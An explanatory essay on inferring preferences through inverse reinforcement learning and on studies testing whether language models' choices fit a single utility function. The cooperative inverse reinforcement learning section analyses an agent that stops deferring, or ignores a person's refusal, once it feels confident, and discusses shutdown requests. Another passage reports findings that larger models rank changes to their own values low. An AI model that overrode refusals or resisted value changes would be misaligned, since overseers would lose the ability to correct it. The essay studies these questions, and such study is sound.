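A booking program can also learn a traveller's utilities from their past bookings, without asking any questions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their purchases.

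How accurate an inferred utility function has to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating someone from finding out what they want. A robot that copies an expert needs only a reward function that leads it to copy well, but a booking program that will face new airlines and timetables needs the traveller's actual preferences.

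### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. A constant reward function is always one of them. If every step gives the same reward and the task never ends, all policies have the same total reward, so any behaviour is optimal.

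Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the constant reward function, which gives no margin. They also added a penalty that favours functions with rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules give the program a definite answer, but the traveller's own reward function may not have the widest margin or rewards in the fewest states.

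Other candidates are much harder to spot than a constant. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied potential-based shaping. Pick any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Each state's potential then counts once on arrival and once, with the opposite sign, on departure. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and that is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment.

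Suppose a traveller can fly to a conference direct or change planes at a hub. Arriving direct has a reward of 8, because the fare is high. Arriving via the hub has a reward of 10 but takes one step longer. Giving the hub a potential of 10, and everything else 0, produces a second reward function:

| | Conference function | Hub function |
|---|---|---|
| Home to conference, direct | 8 | 8 |
| Home to hub | 0 | 9 |
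| Hub to conference | 10 | 0 |
| Total via the hub, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total via the hub, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 9 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, both functions value the hub route at 9 and the direct flight at 8, so an observer can't tell whether the traveller wants a cheap way to reach the conference or loves the hub. If the traveller is in a hurry and their discount factor falls to 0.5, the conference function ranks the direct flight higher, while the hub function still ranks the hub route higher. Watching the traveller in both situations would therefore show which function they have. More generally, Cao and colleagues showed that observations from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports.

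### Learning from imperfect choices

People don't always choose what they like best, so most methods for inferring utilities allow for mistakes. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with βu as the score.

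Suppose the program considers two hypotheses. Under "prefers direct", the direct flight is worth 1 more to the traveller than the cheaper one-stop flight. Under "prefers cheap", it is worth 1 less. With β = 2, a traveller who prefers direct books the direct flight with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a traveller who prefers cheap books it with probability 0.12. If the program starts at 50 per cent for each hypothesis and then sees one direct booking, Bayes' rule gives "prefers direct" a probability of

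(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second direct booking raises the probability to 98 per cent. Each direct booking multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and each one-stop booking divides them by the same factor.

These figures depend on β. With β = 1, the first booking would raise the probability to only 73 per cent. The program can't work out β from the bookings alone, because a traveller with a utility gap of 2 and β = 1 books exactly like one with a gap of 1 and β = 2. This ambiguity does little harm as long as β is positive. But if the traveller chooses badly on purpose, with β = −2, someone who prefers cheap flights books the direct one 88 per cent of the time, and a direct booking raises the program's probability for "prefers cheap" from 50 to 88 per cent.

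### Preferences or mistakes?

Nobody books flights like that, but people do make systematic mistakes, and the program has to decide which bookings are mistakes. Suppose it starts with no opinion about either the traveller's preference or their competence:

| Kind of traveller | Before any booking | After one direct booking |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well, prefers direct | 25% | 44% |
| Chooses well, prefers cheap | 25% | 6% |
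| Chooses badly, prefers direct | 25% | 6% |
| Chooses badly, prefers cheap | 25% | 44% |

The two kinds of traveller who prefer direct still add up to 50 per cent. A thousand more direct bookings would not change that figure.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A planner is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their biases and errors. For example, a planner could ignore rewards and always produce the observed behaviour. Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this ambiguity may remain even when we observe the person in more environments.

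The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. By that standard, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
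- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof is short. Running any planner on its reward function outputs the person's behaviour, so every explanation contains a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description and a few more lines of code, so no other explanation can be much shorter. A few lines are also enough to reverse both the planner and the reward function. Every sensible explanation therefore has a twin of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.)

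Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones because they have to specify each bias precisely. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about twins doesn't depend on this argument, because even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its twin would be almost as short.

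The program therefore needs assumptions that it can't learn from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, its designer could put the probability that the traveller chooses badly on purpose at 1 per cent. One direct booking then raises the probability of "prefers direct" to 87 per cent, and further ones bring it close to 99 per cent but never above, a limit set entirely by the designer's 1 per cent.

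Few people would object to that assumption, but other cases are harder. A traveller who always books at the last minute and pays more may enjoy spontaneity, or may procrastinate and wish they had booked earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. When people disagree, someone has to choose the assumptions for the program.

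### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Suppose the designer has settled on a model of how people choose, and it is slightly wrong. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which errors three standard models tolerate. The models assume that the person always chooses optimally, follows the Boltzmann formula, or maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random (known as maximal causal entropy). With unlimited data, each model recovers the following:

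| Assumed model | Recovers the best policies if the person | Recovers the ranking of all policies if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fits the model exactly, taking every optimal action sometimes | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Follows the formula with any positive β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition | Fits the model with any positive bonus |

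The Boltzmann model is the most robust to wrong assumptions, which is why the booking program could infer the traveller's preference correctly with the wrong value of β. But none of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what each action leads to.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of these errors with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. They show that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, one cannot guarantee any upper limit below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. Two functions 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

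The hub example shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the true figure is 0.899. Shaping can give the hub any potential, say 100,000, without changing what looks optimal at 0.9. At 0.899 the two large amounts no longer quite cancel, and the hub route gains 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, far more than any flight was originally worth.

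A learner that favours small rewards would never choose such a function. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem, for example if the person cares about only a single kind of step. They also prove that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can completely mislead the learner, but the proof relies on reward functions that barely distinguish between policies, and they consider such functions unlikely in practice. Their results therefore rule out a general guarantee, but the typical error could be much smaller than the worst case. However, they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors and better models to smaller ones.

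The three standard models all assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but many studies find that people discount the near future more steeply. The program may also be wrong about the person's options. If a website hid the direct flight, the traveller may have booked the one-stop flight without knowing about the alternative, and the program would wrongly learn that they prefer cheaper flights. Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about a person's options can be catastrophic.

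### Every behaviour maximises something

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations of a person's behaviour was that the person wants to do exactly what they do. With utilities over whole histories, we can explain any agent's behaviour the same way, including that of the agent that paid $15 to get back to flight X. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground.

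The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against people who expect advanced AI to be goal-directed because it will maximise expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, since every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument but argues that it misses a connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directedness.

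That connection depends on what the utilities apply to. The nine holiday packages in Osborne and Rubinstein's survey form 36 pairs, so without ties there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible patterns of answers. If utilities apply only to the packages, the answers must fit a ranking, and only 362,880 patterns (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1) do. Answers chosen by coin toss would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of fitting one. But if a package's utility could depend on everything the person had chosen before, all 69 billion patterns would fit some utility function.

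An observer who fits a utility function therefore learns something only after restricting what the function can depend on, such as final outcomes, the latest state, or a few features like price and journey time. The restriction can be a mistake. For example, staff who follow a company's rule to fly out with one airline and back with another look inconsistent to an observer who scores each flight separately.

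### Measuring goal-directedness

Even with a restricted function, few agents maximise it perfectly, so some researchers measure how well it predicts what an agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines such a measure for a utility function chosen in advance. It allows for agents at every level of competence:

1. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
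2. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts the agent's choices.
3. Score the agent by how much better that policy predicts its choices than random guessing does.

In a Markov decision process, step 2 means finding the best-fitting β. The score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that an agent does well on the function by accident. For a single choice between two flights, the highest possible score is 1 bit. If the function gives the direct flight higher utility, a traveller who always books direct scores 1, one who books direct 88 per cent of the time scores 0.47, and one who books each flight half the time scores 0.

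The levels in step 1 include the lowest as well as the highest, so a traveller who never books the direct flight scores 1, as does one who always books it. An observer has to check whether the best-fitting β is positive, and assume that a negative β doesn't mean the traveller is choosing badly on purpose.

An agent can get a high score without containing the utility function, as the tic-tac-toe lookup table does. If an observer tries every possible utility function over whole histories and keeps the best-scoring one, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation will get the maximum score.

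### Machines that are uncertain what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the person as someone to watch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the person and the machine work together. Both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that teach the machine, and the machine has a reason to let the person decide when it is unsure. The reward function itself stays fixed. (Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences drops that assumption.)

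Suppose the booking program holds a one-stop flight and could switch to the direct one. The switch is worth +1 if the traveller prefers direct flights and −1 if they prefer cheap ones. Let p be the probability the program assigns to the traveller preferring direct flights, and let e be the probability that the traveller makes the wrong decision when asked.

| Action | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Switch without asking | 2p − 1 |
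| Keep the one-stop flight | 0 |
| Let the traveller decide | p − e |

Letting the traveller decide is best if e is lower than both p and 1 − p, so the program defers when the traveller is less likely to be wrong than it is.

With the earlier model and β = 2, the traveller decides wrongly 12 per cent of the time. Before the program has seen any bookings, it gains 0.38 by asking the traveller to decide and nothing by switching without asking. After one direct booking, asking and switching are equally good. After two, switching is worth 0.96 and asking 0.86, so the program stops asking.

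The program may have no reason to obey a refusal. Suppose it has seen two direct bookings and the traveller tells it not to switch. Under its model, the refusal could well be a mistake, so its probability that the traveller prefers direct falls only from 98 to 88 per cent, and switching still has a positive expected value.

A shutdown request matters more when something could go badly wrong. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* emphasises the evidence such a request provides, and a simple calculation shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose an agent gives its plan a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, and otherwise expects a gain of 1. The plan is worth about 0.5 on average. A person would almost certainly object to a disastrous plan, but has only a 12 per cent chance of objecting to a good one by mistake. If the person objects, the chance of disaster rises to about 4 per cent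 and the plan's expected value falls to about −3, so the agent stops. If people can also show how worried they are, their requests become stronger evidence.

This argument holds only if the agent cares about what people want and isn't badly confused about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a warning by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a wrong model of someone's reward function can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. A confident agent has little reason to defer, so uncertainty protects people only if the agent considers the right possibilities.

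### Do people have one utility function?

All these methods assume that the person has a utility function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors object that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a single utility function ignores values that people can't weigh against each other. They propose that AI systems be aligned with standards that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

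Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for choosing between actions, such as a fear of heights or a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Mechanisms that evolved later work over longer periods and with more abstract ideas, so a person can avoid a thorny bush before feeling any pain. Heylighen argues that these mechanisms never combine their outputs into a single utility, and that people settle conflicts between them through something like an inner discussion. He also thinks nobody could write down a complete utility function for the real world, because too many variables interact.

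This is a good objection to programming values by hand, but it has less force against inverse reinforcement learning, which exists because people can't write their values down. The biology also concerns people's internal mechanisms more than their choices, and an animal can act as if it maximised a utility function without adding anything up. Heylighen describes the mechanisms as stand-ins for evolutionary fitness, which is a single standard, although an imperfect stand-in may not rank options consistently.

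Separate mechanisms are a reason to expect inconsistent choices. The earlier agent that switched between journey time and price had two such mechanisms, and its preferences formed a cycle. If the values merely can't be compared, a set of utility functions can represent them, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed. But this doesn't answer Zhi-Xuan and co-authors' objection that preferences leave out part of what people value.

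A single function can also fail when a person's priorities depend on circumstances missing from the program's data. Suppose a traveller wants the direct flight when they have an early meeting, which is 60 per cent of the time, and the cheaper one-stop flight otherwise. The booking program does not record meetings and still has only two hypotheses, "prefers direct" and "prefers cheap". After 60 direct and 40 one-stop bookings, it calculates odds of over 200 million billion to one in favour of "prefers direct". It then stops asking, always books the direct flight, and gets 40 per cent of the trips wrong.

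A single utility function fits the traveller's choices perfectly if "direct flight before an early meeting" and "direct flight with a free morning" are separate outcomes, so a defender of utility functions can reply that the designer drew up the wrong list. But the program would then need to know about meetings, and a designer can't foresee every circumstance that matters to someone.

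## Testing whether one utility function fits a language model's choices

Researchers look for a language model's utility function in its choices, and they can ask it far more questions than a person would tolerate. People got tired answering Osborne and Rubinstein's 36 questions about holidays, but a language model can answer 100,000 questions, each in a new conversation with no memory of the others.

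### The forced-choice procedure

Most studies follow roughly these steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes.
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with only the letter of the one it prefers.
3. Ask again with the outcomes swapped, because many models favour one letter or position.
4. Repeat both versions several times and record how often each outcome wins.
5. Fit a random utility model, such as Bradley–Terry or Thurstone's, to most of the pairs.
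6. Use the fitted scores to predict the winners of the remaining pairs.
7. Take the outcomes three at a time and count the cycles.

Suppose a model chooses between a direct flight and a one-stop flight, ten times in each order. It picks the direct flight all ten times when it is option A, but only four times when it is option B. The direct flight's combined win rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. The fit uses only that figure, so it does not account for the model answering "A" 16 times out of 20.

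We also need to know how a model with no preferences would do. If it answered every question by tossing a coin, the scores would predict about half of the remaining pairs correctly. A quarter of the triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles.

### Larger models, better fit

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this procedure on 23 language models with a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers started with a random selection. They fitted scores to the answers, then concentrated on pairs whose scores were close and whose outcomes had rarely come up. Their version of Thurstone's model gives each outcome its own average score and its own amount of noise.

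Larger models produced fewer cycles, and the fitted scores predicted their remaining choices better. In the largest, under 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

One per cent is far below the 25 per cent expected from choosing by coin toss, but the figure depends on the list of outcomes, because a list full of easy comparisons will produce few cycles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1 per cent rate still means over 200,000 cycles. A utility function can therefore approximate such a model's choices well without representing them exactly.

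As the Allais choices showed, a ranking without cycles can still violate independence, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The difference shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average over the possible candidates. The method didn't guarantee this match, because it estimates utilities from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another and doesn't require a lottery's utility to equal that average. But the average error could be small even if some specific choices violated independence, as in Allais's example.

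Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to find out whether the models contain these utilities. Each probe used a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, produced by an outcome's description, to predict that outcome's score. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. The activations therefore contain information about the preferences, but the model may not use it when choosing. The probes could also be detecting something simpler, such as how pleasant the description sounds. A stronger test would alter the activations and check whether the choices change to match.

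Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rank changes to their own values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and had the model compare these futures with other outcomes. The stronger the reversed preference, the lower larger models tended to rank that future. This resembles the behaviour of the realistic agent that keeps its utility function, but they point out that it doesn't show current models resisting changes to their values.

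Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. This ratio comes from comparing each country's fitted utility curve, a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Because the curves are logarithmic, small differences in utility become large ratios. If two countries have the same a, a difference of 2.3a in b gives a ratio of ten to one, and an error of 0.7a in that difference would double or halve the ratio. The direction of the bias is therefore more believable than its size.

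A fixed utility function should also stay the same when the wording changes. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the scores correlated strongly across seven languages and several phrasings and sets of labels, and when long logs of unrelated programming work came before the question. Other contexts have more effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that prompting a model to feel mild fear stopped it gambling altogether. Retraining changes the scores as well. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

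### Does improving an option make it win more often?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and asked whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, for example by varying the quality of a product. They call the seven versions a ladder. Another language model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the steps were in order and whether they changed only the intended property. Only 9 of 146 ladders clearly passed the second check. It was inconclusive for 115, which they kept unless the ladder failed a different check. The final set had 100 ladders.

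Each tested model then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, with ten comparisons in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, so a single drop from ten wins to nine fails it. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5 per cent of curves passed. Unclear ordering within the ladders can't explain most of the failures, because the models agreed with the intended order in 97 per cent of direct comparisons between two steps.

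Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning (writing out their thinking before answering). The table also lists the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, a looser test that allows small dips.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
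| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models, by as much as 33 percentage points, but it reduced the share of upward trends in all six. This is probably because a flat curve also passes the strict test. If a model always chooses curing a disease over a kayak, however good the kayak, the kayak's win rate is zero at all seven steps and never falls. With reasoning on, at least 22 per cent of Opus 4.6's curves passed without a significant upward trend. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from more lopsided choices, which make dips in the win rate less likely.

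Model size made no consistent difference to the scores. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and a model with 3 billion parameters scored 58.2 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they didn't test this.

The looser measures suggest that many of the failures are small. The steadily rising or falling curve closest to each observed curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. Most strikingly, an early version of GLM-4.5 without chat training passed the strict test on only 10 per cent of curves, yet 87 per cent of its curves had a significant upward trend. (Ajayi and colleagues attribute its low score to trends in the wrong direction, which the second figure contradicts.)

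Small dips could easily be noise. Suppose a model picks a direct flight over a one-stop flight 60 per cent of the time, and picks the same direct flight with a small fee added 59 per cent of the time. In 20 independent trials of each, there is about a 41 per cent chance that the model will pick the direct flight less often without the fee than with it. This can happen at any of the six steps in a ladder.

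But the trials weren't really independent. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. A model without reasoning then gives almost the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt, so its 20 trials contain little more information than two, one for each order. A dip in its curve is more likely to be a stable reaction to some detail of the wording than the result of chance. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling check for how many failures chance could explain, but report no results from it. The trend measures show that most curves move in the right direction overall, but not how many of the remaining failures come from chance and how many from real inconsistency.

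### Does a single ranking fit moral choices?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked the model which of two situations was morally worse. They avoided sampling noise by reading the probability the model gave to each answer before it wrote anything. The situations included a woman throwing her cat across the room and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

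Each situation violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. The situations came in six groups of seven, matched roughly for severity, and each group gives 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues analysed the two presentation orders separately, which makes 12 choice sets for each of five models, all with reasoning turned off.

They put each set through three tests:

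- Weak single order: some ranking of the seven situations agrees with every pair at least half the time.
- Firm single order: some ranking agrees with every pair at least 90 per cent of the time.
- Mixture: the probabilities could come from a model that draws a ranking at random for each choice, with fixed chances for each ranking.

| Model | Weak single order (of 12) | Firm single order (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) |
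|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes are far more than chance would produce, because 21 choices made by coin toss would fit a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. The 90 per cent threshold is also strict, because a model that ranks two situations as equally bad fails it no matter how consistent its choices are.

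The order of presentation is a bigger problem for these models than the failures are. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the violations. For Llama 4's fifth group, the swap almost exactly reversed the ranking, with only two neighbouring principles out of place. A model would produce this reversal if it always picked the first situation and the pairs came from one fixed list. The situation at the top of the list would beat all the others, the next would beat all those below it, and so on. The model would pass all three tests without any moral preferences, so some of the 36 passes may reflect position bias.

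Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many earlier studies had done. Four of the five averages fitted both a weak single order and a mixture, and all four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mixture although none of its 12 sets did. An invented example with three options shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority ranking |
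|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | None (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | None (B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B) |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A ≻ B ≻ C |

Neither set fits a mixture either, but their average does. Averaging can create a fit to a mixture in this way, but it can't remove one, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture.

Wasson and colleagues say that the average rankings match none of the individual sets. Their results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking for the fourth group in both orders, so its average does describe some of its choices.

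If a model always picks the first situation, averaging over the two presentation orders gives 50 per cent for every pair, which correctly removes the spurious ranking. Averaging over groups of situations, however, hides real differences in how the model judges different situations. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so we can't tell which kind of averaging produced their tidy results.

### One noisy ordering or several?

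A mixture test checks whether a model has several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that language models do, because the usual explanation, a single ranking plus noise, fails.

If a language model has one score for each option and the same noise affects them all, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. For example, if it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A's score is further above C's than B's is, and a larger difference in scores makes the higher-scoring option win more often. Weak stochastic transitivity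 requires only that the model choose A over C at least half the time. If it does so 75 per cent of the time in this example, the weak condition holds and the strong one fails by 5 percentage points.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a self-driving car might have to sacrifice. The researchers used four wordings and presented the options in both orders. They then calculated how large the shortfalls would be if a single ranking with equal noise had produced the choices.

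The actual shortfalls were larger in all 28 combinations of model and task, even within a single wording and order. The typical excess was a negligible 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, but 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

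These results don't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' model, although Chawla and colleagues group it with those they reject. The model allows some options' scores to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and A's noise has a standard deviation of 3 while the others have almost none. B then beats C practically every time, but A beats C only 75 per cent of the time. That violates the strong condition, even though each option has a single average score. Only violations of the weak condition, such as GPT-OSS's cycle, are evidence against a model with unequal noise.

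Reasonable preferences can also violate the strong condition, as with the travellers who barely notice a small fee. They nearly always choose the direct flight without the fee over the one with it, so the strong condition requires them to choose the fee-free flight over the one-stop flight at least as often. They do so only 60 per cent of the time. Some items in the self-driving car task resemble each other as the two direct flights do, because they combine the same few characteristics.

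Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws one of several orderings each time it answers, then chooses according to Bradley–Terry, with some extra chance of picking either option at random. Their fits used between one and almost five orderings, weighted by how often each is drawn, so two equally common orderings count as two. In simulations, the method was reliable up to four. In most cases, the mixture of orderings predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ordering, and it did best on half-lives and the self-driving car.

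In eight of the 28 cases, however, the fit produced a single ordering, even though the earlier test had ruled out a single ordering. For example, OLMo 3's choices about half-lives had an excess shortfall of nearly 8 points. Something other than a mixture must have caused the violations in these cases. The orderings also may not reflect values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

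This is compatible with Wasson and colleagues' finding that only 13 of 60 sets fit a mixture. Chawla and colleagues test whether several orderings predict choices better than one, which can be true even if neither fits exactly. Their model could not exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed, however many orderings it used. Any choices it produced would pass Wasson and colleagues' mixture test, since Bradley–Terry choices and coin tosses are themselves mixtures of rankings. Chawla and colleagues also fit their mixtures to data combined over wordings and orders, and averaging makes a mixture easier to fit.

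Firm choices make it harder. If A always beats B and B always beats C, every ranking in the mixture puts A above B and B above C, so A must always beat C. If A beats C only half the time, no mixture fits, although a single weak order does. With rates of 60, 60 and 40 per cent, the opposite is true. The majorities form a cycle, but these rankings produce the rates exactly:

| Ranking | Chance of drawing it |
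|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 40% |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 20% |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 20% |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 20% |

### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions when cycles are counted as a share of triples. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or 1.9 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent in Mazeika and colleagues' largest models. The conclusions differ in tone mainly because of the all-or-nothing test, in which a choice set fails if any of its 35 triples is a cycle. If each triple had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a cycle, 30 per cent of the sets would fail.

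How transitive a model's choices are also depends on the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), 12 models chose between investments described only by an expected return and a measure of risk, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. A simple formula could rank those investments, whereas Wasson and colleagues deliberately matched their moral violations for severity. Even with investments, changing an option's position or adding a clearly inferior third option altered how strongly the models preferred one option to another. Such shifts can easily change the ranking of options that are close in value, but rarely do so for options that are far apart.

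| Study | Reasoning | Options | What counts against a single utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | No | 500 very different outcomes, orders averaged | Cycles and wrong predictions |
| Buchanan and Foster | No | Investments described by two numbers | Cycles, and effects of position or irrelevant options |
| Ajayi and colleagues | On and off | Seven versions of an outcome against 30 others, orders averaged | Any fall in the win rate |
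| Wasson and colleagues | No | Seven moral violations of similar severity, orders separate | Any cycle in a set of 21 pairs |
| Chawla and colleagues | Some models | 50 items of one kind, orders combined and separate | Larger shortfalls than equal noise allows |

Reasoning probably explains some of the disagreement. Tak and colleagues tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly and found that models satisfied them more often when they could reason first. The ladder results mostly agree, except for those from GLM-4.5. Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off to read the probabilities of the first word, so they may have measured default choices that would change if the same models could reason first.

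The evidence that larger models fit a utility function better is weaker. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found starts with models of half a billion parameters, some of which can barely follow the question. Among the more capable models of 2026, the harder tests show no clear trend with size. Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested, was almost perfectly consistent about cities but among the least consistent about whom to sacrifice. Even if larger models do fit better, it may just be because they understand the options better.

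### Gaps, indifference and completeness

A forced choice always produces an answer, so it can't show whether the model ranks the two options. A 50 per cent win rate could mean that the model is indifferent, that it has a preferential gap, or that it always answers "A".

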